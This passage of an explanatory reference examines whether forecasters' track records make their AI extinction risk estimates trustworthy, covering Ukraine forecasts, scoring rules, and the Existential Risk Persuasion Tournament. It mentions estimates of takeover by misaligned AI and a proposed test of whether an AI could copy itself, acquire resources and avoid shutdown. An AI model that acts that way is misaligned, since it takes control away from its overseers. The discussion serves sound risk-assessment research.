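| 70% and 40% | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.09 | about 37 |
| 70% and 60% | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.01 | about 340 |

The questions must also be independent. Questions about Kyiv, three of six cities and Zelensky's survival together provide little more evidence than a question about Kyiv alone. Graubard, who did better on the invasion than almost anyone, accepts that nobody can tell who was right about the probability without a very large track record. He still thinks a forecast of 33% two weeks before the invasion was probably a mistake, and says many people had no theory of what each side wanted and what it would sacrifice to get it.

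### Remembering the successes

Lists of successful forecasts are a poor guide to skill, because someone chose what to include. If 100 people predict five yes-or-no events by tossing coins, about three of them will get all five right, and they will appear skilled to anyone who doesn't see the other results.

A summary of a single forecast can also be selective. In its own summary, Metaculus describes a steady rise from 52% on 18 January to 65% on 12 February, leaving out the fall to 44% between those dates. Each figure is accurate, but a reader would not guess that the crowd's overall score was below zero.

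The forecasting team Samotsvety lists among its achievements a fourth place on one market's leaderboard, which it says it reached with a single large bet on the invasion of Ukraine. One bet is weak evidence of forecasting skill. The team's first places in INFER's 2020 and 2021 seasons are much better evidence, because they depended on many questions that someone else had chosen.

People talk less about the fall of Kabul. Hanania recalls that until a week before the Taliban took the city in August 2021, Metaculus gave a 60% chance that this would happen by 2026, which implied only a small chance that it would happen within the week. In May, Hanania had given a 55% chance that the city would fall by the end of the year. Metaculus did much better on Ukraine, so judging it by either case alone would give a misleading impression of how well it foresees wars.

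### A contest with 71 questions

A contest avoids this problem if the organizers choose the questions in advance and count every answer. Early in 2022 Alexander and two statisticians asked 508 people to give probabilities for 71 yes-or-no questions about the coming year. One was whether Russia would invade Ukraine, and another was whether the Dow Jones stock index would end the year above 35,000. Entrants could spend at most five minutes researching each question. Astral Codex Ten reports how different methods ranked on the 61 questions that also had prediction markets:

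| Method | Share of entrants it beat |
|---|---|
| Answering 50% to everything | 11% |
| The median superforecaster | 84% |
| The average of all 508 entrants | 84% |
| The combined forecast of 12 superforecasters | 97% |
| Prediction markets | 99.5% |

The contest results are better evidence of skill than any story about Ukraine, because the superforecasters had earned their title beforehand and did well on questions that nobody had picked to make them look good. The markets' lead is less informative because traders could do as much research as they liked.

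The scores also show how hard the questions were. The contest used a logarithmic score, on which perfect foresight would score 0 and always answering 50% would score 40.21. The best of the 508 people scored 25.68, the same as someone who gave the correct answer a probability of 64% every time.

The invasion influenced the ranking even though the contest had 71 questions. The winner, Ryan Kupyn, thought the other entrants were underestimating the chance of an invasion, and that an invasion would also affect inflation, share prices and cryptocurrencies. He made his answers to all these questions more extreme because only first place mattered to him. He says he would probably have done much worse than average if Russia had not invaded. The eighth-place entrant also exaggerated his probabilities to improve his chance of winning. A prize for first place gives people a reason to gamble, even under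 a scoring rule that normally rewards honesty. The results for groups and averages are therefore more reliable than the ranking of the top individuals.

### Questions nobody asked

Russia spent months massing troops where satellites could photograph them, so forecasting sites had time to write questions about an invasion. Many surprises come with less warning. A fairer test would be to choose important events first and then look for forecasts published before them. Three obvious candidates are the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, the fall of Syria's president Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026.

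Forecasters can fail on such events by giving them too low a probability or by never considering them. Only the first mistake harms a track record, so a forecasting site could score very well on every question it posted and still give no warning of the year's most important event.

In November 2025 *The Economist* published superforecasters' predictions for 2026. According to Good Judgment, these focused on refueling a spacecraft in orbit, the US midterm elections, tariffs, the war in Ukraine and the Nobel Peace Prize. War with Iran was not among the topics named, although Israel and the United States had both bombed the country in June 2025. The superforecasters were answering the magazine's questions, so the omission was not their mistake. But someone who used those topics as a guide to the dangers of 2026 would have overlooked a war that began three months later. Sites where users write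 their own questions should have fewer such gaps.

It is hard to decide which question would have counted as a warning of the Hamas attack. Israel and Hamas had fought four wars in 15 years, which began in 2008, 2012, 2014 and 2021, so a forecaster could reasonably have put the chance of another in 2023 at about 27%. That forecast would have scored better than a lower one, but it would not have prepared anyone for an attack that killed about 1,200 people, most of them in one day. A question about an attack on that scale would have been far more useful, but to ask it, someone would have had to think of such an attack.

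A question about Assad would have been easy to write, because "Will he still be president at the end of the year?" covers every way he could lose power. If we start by treating every yearly chance of losing power as equally likely, his 24 years in power imply a 1 in 26 chance, or about 4%, that he would fall in the next year. The rebel offensive that removed him lasted less than two weeks, so forecasters had little time to raise their estimates. A 4% forecast would have received a very poor Brier score of 0.92, but it might still have been reasonable, because someone who gives 4% to each of 25 long-serving rulers should expect one of them to fall each year on average.

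A surprise is evidence about forecasters' accuracy only if they made dated forecasts before it happened. Even without such forecasts, officials can still learn from it that the usefulness of a list of probabilities depends on which questions were asked. Broad questions, such as whether Russia will invade any other country this year, cover more possibilities than narrow ones but give less guidance about what to prepare for.

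Hundreds of people have estimated the risk of human extinction from AI, so any unasked questions are more likely to be about how it could happen. A forecaster who adds up the probabilities of the routes they can think of will leave out the others, much as forecasters who predicted Ukraine's defeat did not account for how much the West would help. Graubard says he did not foresee how deeply the United States would get involved. De Neufville, talking about ordinary political questions, suggests that events nobody has thought of can account for a 2% probability on their own, which is five times the superforecasters' whole estimate of AI extinction risk by 2100.

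### New wars and new kinds of event

The invasion of Ukraine was a new instance of a known kind of event. Europe had not seen a war on that scale since 1945, but Russia had sent troops into Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014, and historians have recorded hundreds of invasions and sieges. The wars in Gaza and Iran and the falls of Kabul and Assad also belong to known kinds. Forecasters can count earlier cases of such events and learn from each new one how to judge the next.

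The war in Ukraine raised the possibility of an unprecedented event, a nuclear war between two nuclear powers. In March 2022 eight forecasters, from Samotsvety and elsewhere, estimated the chance that a nuclear explosion would kill a given person in London within the next month. Their combined estimate was 24 in a million. The individual estimates, expressed as the average loss of life expectancy, ranged from less than a minute to about two days, a factor of roughly 3,000 or more. Forecasts of the invasion itself had varied much less. About a week before it began, most of the 900 people forecasting it on Metaculus gave it a probability between 60% and 80%.

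Disagreement that wide resembles the spread of estimates for AI extinction. London survived the month, but it very probably would have whether the true chance was 24 in a million or a hundred times higher, so the outcome could not show which of the eight had been closest. The forecasts that researchers have been able to score are overwhelmingly about known kinds of event, such as wars, elections and epidemics, whereas extinction caused by AI would be a new kind. Practiced forecasters have shown some skill at the known kinds, but even there they can be badly wrong about something as basic as which army is stronger.

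## How many forecasts it takes to expose an exaggerated small risk

There was no nuclear explosion in London in March 2022, but that could not show which of the eight forecasters had best estimated the risk, because a month without one is consistent with almost any small probability. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a very long track record would not help. Suppose forecaster A puts the chance of AI extinction at 1%, forecaster B puts it at one in a million, and A has the better record. They say A may still overstate every tiny risk by orders of magnitude, because such errors hardly affect a forecaster's score.

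### Narayanan and Kapoor's two forecasters

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that an exaggerated small risk is very hard to detect. Two forecasters, F and G, answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F knows each true probability and states it. G knows them too but never says less than 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. Narayanan and Kapoor find that it takes about a hundred million forecasts under logarithmic scoring, and a trillion under Brier scoring, before F has a 95% chance of getting the better score. They therefore call this kind of exaggeration "simply empirically undetectable".

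A footnote gives the steps, leaving out constant factors:

1. F and G differ only on questions with a true probability below 1%, which make up 1% of the total.
2. On those questions, F's expected lead is about 0.01 under the logarithmic score and 0.01², or 0.0001, under the Brier score.
3. Averaging over all the questions divides the lead by 100, to 0.0001 and 0.000001.
4. Luck affects the scores far more. The variance of a score on one question is about 0.1, so luck typically moves an average over N questions by √(0.1/N).
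5. F wins reliably only when that amount is well below the lead. It is about a third of the logarithmic lead after a hundred million forecasts, and about a third of the Brier lead after a trillion.

With the constants included, the numbers are about two billion and two trillion, so the footnote's figures are too low by factors of about 20 and 2, respectively. The footnote also assumes that F and G forecast different sets of events, which is a larger problem.

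### Giving both forecasters the same questions

If G happens to be asked about many near-certain events and F about many toss-ups, G will probably score better despite being the worse forecaster. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, separates this luck from skill by splitting the expected Brier score into p(1 − p), where p is the event's true probability, and the squared difference between the forecast and p. The first part is the same for everyone who answers the same questions, and only the second depends on skill. A fair test of F and G should therefore give both the same questions, as tournaments such as IARPA's do.

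MacKay (2025) compares two forecasters question by question in *Who has the best probabilities?* Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.2%, and F forecasts 0.2% while G forecasts 1%. If the event doesn't happen, F's Brier score is better by 0.000096. If it does, F's is worse by 0.0159. On average F leads by 0.000064, the square of the gap between the two forecasts. The variance of the difference is 4p(1 − p) times that square, which gives a standard deviation of 0.0007. In the footnote's version, the standard deviation of a single score is about 0.3. On the 99% of questions where F and G agree, the difference is zero, so those questions add no random variation to the comparison.

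The following figures are this reference's own calculation. Write ε for the lowest probability G will state, here 0.01. Over questions with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and ε, F's lead per question has these approximate values:

| | Average lead | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | ε/4 | ε/4 |
| Brier score | ε²/3 | ε³/3 |

A normally distributed quantity falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean 5% of the time. F therefore has a 95% chance of winning after 1.645² × variance ÷ lead² questions, which is 10.8/ε under the logarithmic score and 8.1/ε under the Brier score. If the true probabilities range from 0 to 1, only a fraction ε of the questions distinguish F from G, so F needs 1/ε times as many questions in total.

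| Questions F needs for a 95% chance of winning | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions for F and G (Narayanan and Kapoor) | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Same questions, true probabilities from 0 to 1 | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Same questions, only those with true probabilities below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

It now takes roughly 100,000 questions under either score, or 1,000 if only the unlikely events count. The organizers of a real contest wouldn't know which events have true probabilities below 1%, but they could pick out the questions on which F and G disagree before they learn the outcomes.

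About 1,000 such questions are enough. F expects about 5 of the 1,000 events to happen and G expects 10. F loses only if about 10 or more happen, and the chance of that is around 3%.

These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because they rely on a normal approximation that works poorly when few events happen. Someone who did not already know that F was better would also want stronger evidence than a narrow win. A conventional significance test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs about three times as many questions.

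Slighter exaggeration is harder to catch. If G's minimum were 0.01% instead of 1%, F would need about 100,000 of the relevant questions, or a billion questions of all kinds. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) describes a related limit for forecasts that cover a range of outcomes, such as how much rain will fall. No proper scoring rule can distinguish the true distribution from one that is wrong only about the extremes. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that any track record will miss some exaggeration, but a minimum of 1% is far easier to detect than they calculate.

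### Counting events that do not happen

A simpler test needs no second forecaster. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events that in fact almost never happen. If 1% were right, the chance that none of them would happen is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A record of 300 questions without an event therefore makes 1% implausible. In general it takes about 3 divided by the stated probability:

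| Stated probability | Questions without an event that make it implausible |
|---|---|
| 3% | 100 |
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.38% | 800 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 |
| One in a million | 3 million |

Distinguishing a one-in-ten-thousand risk from a one-in-a-million risk takes about 30,000 questions. If none of the events happens, the higher estimate becomes implausible, while a forecaster who said one in a million would have expected that result 97% of the time.

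The events have to be independent. Three hundred questions about whether different banks will fail this year might all depend on whether there is a financial crisis. If the banks fall into ten independent groups, and the banks in each group fail or survive together, the chance of no failures is about 90% even if every bank's risk of failing really is 1%.

The best-known forecasting records fail this test for another reason. The organizers of IARPA's tournament tried to leave out very unlikely events, so F and G would have given the same answer to nearly all of the more than 400 questions that Tetlock and colleagues count. As Narayanan and Kapoor say, a good score in that tournament is therefore almost no evidence about whether a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. This problem comes from the choice of questions, which organizers could change.

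Collecting enough forecasts would probably require machines, or people whose job is to forecast. Even for ordinary questions, *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020) finds that a contest's winner would have needed to forecast about 576 matches to have a 95% chance of beating all 56 rivals, assuming the winner's probabilities were exactly right. It notes that making hundreds of forecasts would be very burdensome for people. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasters, estimates that detecting a small advantage over market prices takes between 2,200 and 15,500 predictions.

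### Exaggeration that researchers have caught

Weather forecasters make enough predictions to expose an exaggerated small risk. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared the channel's forecasts for 42 American locations with what happened over 14 months. The channel gave a 20% chance of rain later the same day 4,930 times. It rained about 270 of those times (5.5%), but would have rained about 990 times if the forecasts had been accurate. Bickel and Kim attribute this partly to the channel's human forecasters, whose interventions biased the low probabilities. The forecasters' tools may have caused the bias, because the forecasters changed only the verbal forecast, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a computer program then changed the probability.

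A 20% chance of rain is not a tiny risk, but larger samples make it possible to check much smaller differences in probability. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) examined almost 13 million rain forecasts and found that one company could meaningfully forecast in steps of one percentage point.

For rarer events, researchers can use simulated worlds, which they can rerun from the same starting point. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) gave 24 AI models written reports on cities from an open-source version of the game SimCity and asked what would happen over the next three to ten game years. They ran each city forward 1,000 times to find the true probabilities. On 940 questions about rare events, the true probability averaged 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, with more capable models exaggerating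 less.

Part of this gap comes from how Lee and colleagues chose the questions. They kept those that turned out to have a true probability of 5% or less, so a forecaster who could not tell these events from more likely ones would appear to exaggerate the risks even if well calibrated overall. But all 24 models erred in the same direction, and eight did worse than a simple base rate taken from other cities. The experiment shows that researchers can directly measure how much forecasters exaggerate small risks when they can replay the world.

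An exaggerated small risk is hard to expose when events can't be replayed, as with earthquakes. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, imagine 10,000 map squares and two forecasts, one giving each square a 0.1% chance of an earthquake and the other a third of that. If the lower forecast is right, a cautious statistical test detects the exaggeration only about 15% of the time and is otherwise inconclusive. The detection rate is low because, even across 10,000 squares, one forecast implies only about ten earthquakes and the other about three.

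Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, argues that the sample size that matters is the number of rare events, not the number of forecasts. When such events are scarce, a standard test tends to favor whichever forecaster made less allowance for them, whether or not that forecaster is better. Coelho compared models that estimate the daily loss a stock index should exceed on only 2.5% of days. In 250-day periods, 18.4% of the significant results in favor of the less cautious model contradicted the ranking on the remaining days, compared with 6.9% of those in favor of the more cautious one. Short records can therefore make forecasters who understate a risk look good, which is the opposite of the error that worries Narayanan and Kapoor.

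Many independent questions about unlikely events can, in principle, reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. A forecaster who passed such a test could still be wrong about AI extinction.

### Does the logarithmic score reward high estimates?

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the logarithmic score's infinite penalty for ruling out something that then happens gives unsure forecasters a reason to report a number near the top of their range. The penalty is real, but an honest forecaster has already allowed for it. Someone who believes the probability is q and reports p expects a logarithmic score of

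q ln(p) + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

This is highest where its slope, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero, which happens only when p = q. The table shows how much someone who believes 0.1% should expect to lose by reporting something else:

| Reported probability | Expected loss, logarithmic score | Expected loss, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0.000001 |
| 0.01% | 0.0014 | 0.0000008 |
| 0.1% (honest) | 0 | 0 |
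| 1% | 0.0067 | 0.00008 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Suppose a forecaster believes a risk is 0.1%. Under the logarithmic score, reporting 1% adds almost five times as much to the expected penalty as reporting 0.01%. The forecaster would have to understate the risk by a factor of more than 2,000 to do as badly as by reporting 1%. The score's infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that happens is a good reason never to report zero, but not a reason to report 1% instead of 0.1%. Being unsure among several estimates doesn't justify exaggerating either, since their mean is itself an honest probability.

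MacKay describes a similar scheme for paying an earthquake forecaster, who loses a share of each day's pay equal to the probability they state. If the right forecast is one in a million, someone who says one in ten loses almost a tenth of their pay by exaggerating. When an earthquake comes, that person loses a further 2.3 days' pay, while someone who had said one in a million loses 13.8. The scheme therefore penalizes exaggeration on every day without an earthquake, contrary to the claim that no scoring rule penalizes it adequately.

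These incentives work only if the reward rises in proportion to the score, and a prize for first place does not. Someone who wants to win a contest about rare events might forecast a probability near zero, because that will usually win. A forecaster who mainly fears public disgrace might overstate a risk to be safe.

If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to impose the infinite penalty. The only score a forecaster could receive is the one for survival, ln(1 − p), which is highest when p is zero. A forecaster who cared only about that score would have a reason to report a low number. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves doubt that forecasters respond to such distant incentives.

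## Whether skill on questions that resolve carries over to AI catastrophe

Some defenders of AI risk estimates argue that if a forecaster's probabilities for elections, wars and epidemics are well calibrated, their probability for AI extinction is probably good too. They assume that forecasting skill carries over from forecasts people can check to one they can't. Psychologists call this carryover "transfer".

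Questions about AI extinction differ from the questions forecasters usually answer in four ways, each of which may limit how well skill carries over. The first is subject. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. The second is time, since most of IARPA's questions resolved within a year and 2100 is more than 70 years away. The third is rarity, since IARPA tried to leave out very unlikely events. The fourth is feedback. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a field with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

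A listener who is unsure whether forecasting skill carries over to AI catastrophe can average the forecaster's estimate with their own, weighting the forecaster's by the probability that it does. For example, a listener whose own estimate is 5% might hear 0.38% from a forecaster with an excellent record. If they think there is a 50% chance that the skill carries over, their new estimate should be 0.5 × 0.38% + 0.5 × 5%, or 2.7%. Even if they are 90% sure, it should be 0.84%, more than twice the forecaster's figure. The same doubt changes a high estimate proportionally less. A listener who starts at 0.1% and thinks there is a 50% chance that the skill of a forecaster who says 25% carries over should move to about 12.6%, or about half the forecaster's figure. Anyone who cites a good record in support of a very low estimate therefore needs strong evidence that the skill carries over.

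### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT from June to October 2022, partly to look for such evidence. It recruited 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so the two figures are probably reversed.

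The tournament had four stages:

1. Each participant forecast alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts.
3. The organizers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, who debated and revised their forecasts.
4. Each mixed team read another team's arguments and could revise again.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on this. They could win prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. For dates after 2030, the institute rewarded them for predicting one another's forecasts, since it could not wait for the outcomes.

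The tournament defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. These were the median forecasts:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
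| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Estimates varied widely within each group. The middle half of the experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. The top of that range was at least 100 times the superforecasters' 25th percentile, so at least a quarter of the superforecasters gave estimates of about 0.12% or lower.

The experts' median comes from only 29 people, who may not be typical of AI experts. In a discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

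The answer format may also have mattered. In a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower when people answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or had thought about the subject before. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could account for the difference between 0.38% and 3%.

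Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, despite rewards for good arguments. They also found that people who were very worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. One explanation is that people look harder for evidence against their views when they might soon be proved wrong. Another is that the two sides expect the same things over the next few years but disagree about what follows.

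The format may have contributed too. Participants recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the details in the meantime. They also recalled struggling to follow other people's hasty notes. One wished for live calls instead of comment threads.

The disagreement had less effect on what participants wanted to fund. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters favored AI even though they thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely to cause a catastrophe by 2100, perhaps because they thought AI safety had less funding relative to the risk.

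After the tournament, the institute asked what participants would think if AGI arrived by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or that transforms the economy as much. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' without this assumption and six times with it, so different views about when AGI would arrive do not explain most of the gap.

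### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. They covered AI, climate technology, and nuclear and biological weapons. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

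Experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have been at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. But individual forecasters could not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than choosing between experts and superforecasters could have. Even the medians only weakly outperformed the assumption of no change and did not outperform the extended trend.

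The algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. AI progress was different. The table gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
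|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches the Olympiad's gold standard by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Experts gave each of the four outcomes 2.2 to 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying these ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts' view of AI progress. But all four reflect one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, so the evidence is closer to a single result with odds of about 3 to 1. It also supports only the experts' expectations about capabilities, since winning a gold medal in mathematics does not show that an AI would harm anyone.

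On climate technology, the superforecasters were closer than the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Superforecasters expected less change than experts in both climate technology and AI, which helped them on climate and hurt them on AI. Their low estimates of the risk of AI extinction may come partly from the same habit. The habit helps on most questions, but their record cannot show whether it helps on AI extinction.

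### Accuracy and worry

The institute also divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates of long-term risks. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. People who had forecast the first three years well were about as worried about AI as the others.

Because of this result, neither side can claim that the XPT's most accurate forecasters tend to share its view of the danger. But the result does not show that short-run skill is useless for long-run questions. Testing that would require comparing forecasters' accuracy on both kinds of question, and their forecasts of extinction by 2100 can't be scored yet. If the right estimate is about 1%, the most accurate short-run forecasters could be closer to it on average, with some above it and some below, and their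 accuracy would still not correlate with their estimates.

The test could also have missed a moderate correlation. With 169 people, a correlation has to be at least about 0.15 to be distinguishable from chance. Scores on 38 questions also depend a good deal on luck, which weakens any correlation with them. If the correlation between true skill and worry is 0.3, and skill accounts for a quarter of the variation in scores, the expected correlation between scores and worry is 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15. Researchers would miss a correlation of that size about half the time.

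Even a strong correlation would have been hard to interpret. If most questions resolve with little change, people who expect little change will score well and will probably also doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe. Accuracy would then correlate with low risk estimates even if those estimates were wrong. A set of questions only about AI benchmarks could have produced the opposite correlation.

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. The institute will then be able to check whether people who forecast well over three years also forecast well over eight. That would test whether skill carries over, though only to a somewhat longer horizon.

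### Good forecasters who disagree

If a good record were enough to make an AI estimate trustworthy, forecasters with good records should roughly agree. The team Samotsvety has one of the best records. In the 2021 season of the forecasting site INFER, its relative score was −3.26 (lower is better), compared with −0.89 for the second-best team and −0.27 for the site's paid professionals. On Good Judgment Open, the Brier scores listed for Samotsvety's members are 18% to 37% better than the median forecaster's.

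In September 2022 the team published a combined estimate of 25% for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, assuming that no other catastrophe came first. Other practiced forecasters gave much lower numbers for related events:

| Forecasters | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | AI reduces humanity to below 5,000 people by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Good Judgment's superforecasters | Power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070 | 1% |
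| Metaculus users | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 1.9% |
| Samotsvety | Misaligned AI takes over by 2100 | 25% |

Different definitions account for part of the spread. An AI could take over and leave people alive, so the chance of a takeover should be higher than the chance of extinction. The second row is the fairest comparison with Samotsvety's figure, because it also includes catastrophes that people survive. But the second row's deadline is 30 years earlier, and the superforecasters did not regard every loss of power to AI as an existential catastrophe. These differences seem too small to explain a factor of 25.

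The two groups also overlap. At least eight of the members listed on Samotsvety's site are superforecasters, so there are people with certified records on both sides of the disagreement. Members may have joined partly because they shared an interest in AI risk, and the team's discussions may then have strengthened their views. The same could be true of the superforecasters, who have also spent years discussing forecasts with one another. An official who trusted only people with excellent records would still have to choose between about 1% and 25%.

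### Forecasts over 25 years

Researchers have a little evidence on whether forecasting skill lasts over long horizons. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock asked experts to estimate the chances of nuclear proliferation and of changes in national borders over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. He and his colleagues published the scores in 2023. Specialists beat generalists at predicting proliferation but not border changes. Accuracy also fell faster over time for border changes, where expertise had given no advantage in the short run.

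This modestly supports transfer, since knowledge that helped with the near future also seems to have helped with the more distant one. But Tetlock and his colleagues deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance. Only a handful of countries have ever acquired nuclear weapons, and an expert in 1988 could list most of the plausible candidates. AI has changed far more in the past five years than the list of nuclear powers has in 25. The study also tested specialists in world politics rather than superforecasters. Nobody can score superforecasters over 25 years until the late 2030s, because their tournament began in 2011.

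### Predicting what other people will say

The XPT's reciprocal scores measured how well participants guessed the forecasts of the other experts and superforecasters. If good forecasters are also good at this, the scores might identify the most reliable people long before 2100. Hadshar reports some evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, but says it is unclear whether they do on long-range ones.

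The people who scored best were less worried about AI:

| Median estimate of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.38% (88 people) | 3% (29 people) |
| Top fifth in reciprocal scoring | 0.088% (16 people) | 0.24% (5 people) |

The drop among experts is striking, but it is based on five people. The superforecasters may have scored better simply because they know one another's habits. They are a fairly small social group and have discussed many forecasts together. They were better than experts at guessing what other superforecasters would say, but no better at guessing what experts would say.

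People also tend to assume that others think as they do. Someone whose own estimate is 0.3% will easily guess that the superforecasters' median is near 0.4%, while someone whose estimate is 20% may guess too high. Holding a low estimate could therefore improve a person's reciprocal score even if that estimate were no closer to the truth. If most participants had been worried, the same method might have favored high estimates. The method measures how well people predict the crowd's estimates, so it supports the low numbers only if the crowd is a good guide to the future.

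### Looking for an early test

The XPT's participants had 59 questions to debate, so some of them may never have fully explored their disagreement about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore organized a smaller project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In this adversarial collaboration, 22 people who disagreed strongly worked together to find out what evidence would settle their dispute. The median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% among the worried group, who were AI experts, and 0.12% among the skeptics, who were mainly superforecasters.

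Again, neither group changed its view much. The participants then searched for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds as much as possible. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the participants expected even a top crux to narrow the gap between the groups by only about one percentage point out of 20.

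It is hard to settle the matter with a track record because the worried and skeptical participants gave similar answers to many short-run questions, as did the most and least worried people in the XPT on 45 shorter-run indicators. If one forecaster gives an event an 88% chance and another gives it 90%, its occurrence favors the second by a ratio of only 1.02 to 1. More than 100 such independent events would all have to happen for the ratio to reach 10 to 1.

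The two groups were closer on whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Skeptics put the chance at 30% and worried participants at 40%. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon a disaster might come and how complete it would be, and we can't learn much about either from forecasts that resolve this decade.

### Forecasts of AI progress in 2025 and 2026

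Researchers can at least find out who forecasts AI itself well, and the record is mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts with the scores AI models reached on five benchmarks by the end of 2025. The medians were about right for AI research tasks and advanced mathematics, and fairly close for software repair and computer use. They were 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, perhaps because respondents judged the test to be hard instead of extending the trend in scores.

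The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys AI experts, about 60 superforecasters and members of the public every month. In 2025, experts gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the famous mathematics problems known as the Millennium Prize Problems (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year (Alexander, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, 2026). That November, a mathematician at Anthropic who had been working with the company's AI model Claude posted a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis (AI Forecast Ledger, *The Wire*, 2026). Events with a 5% chance should happen now and then, but Alexander says that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

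The panel's survey of April and May 2026 gives another example. The evaluation group METR measures how long a software task AI can complete with 80% success, based on the time a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports. Most of the increase that both groups had expected over eight months took place in under three weeks.

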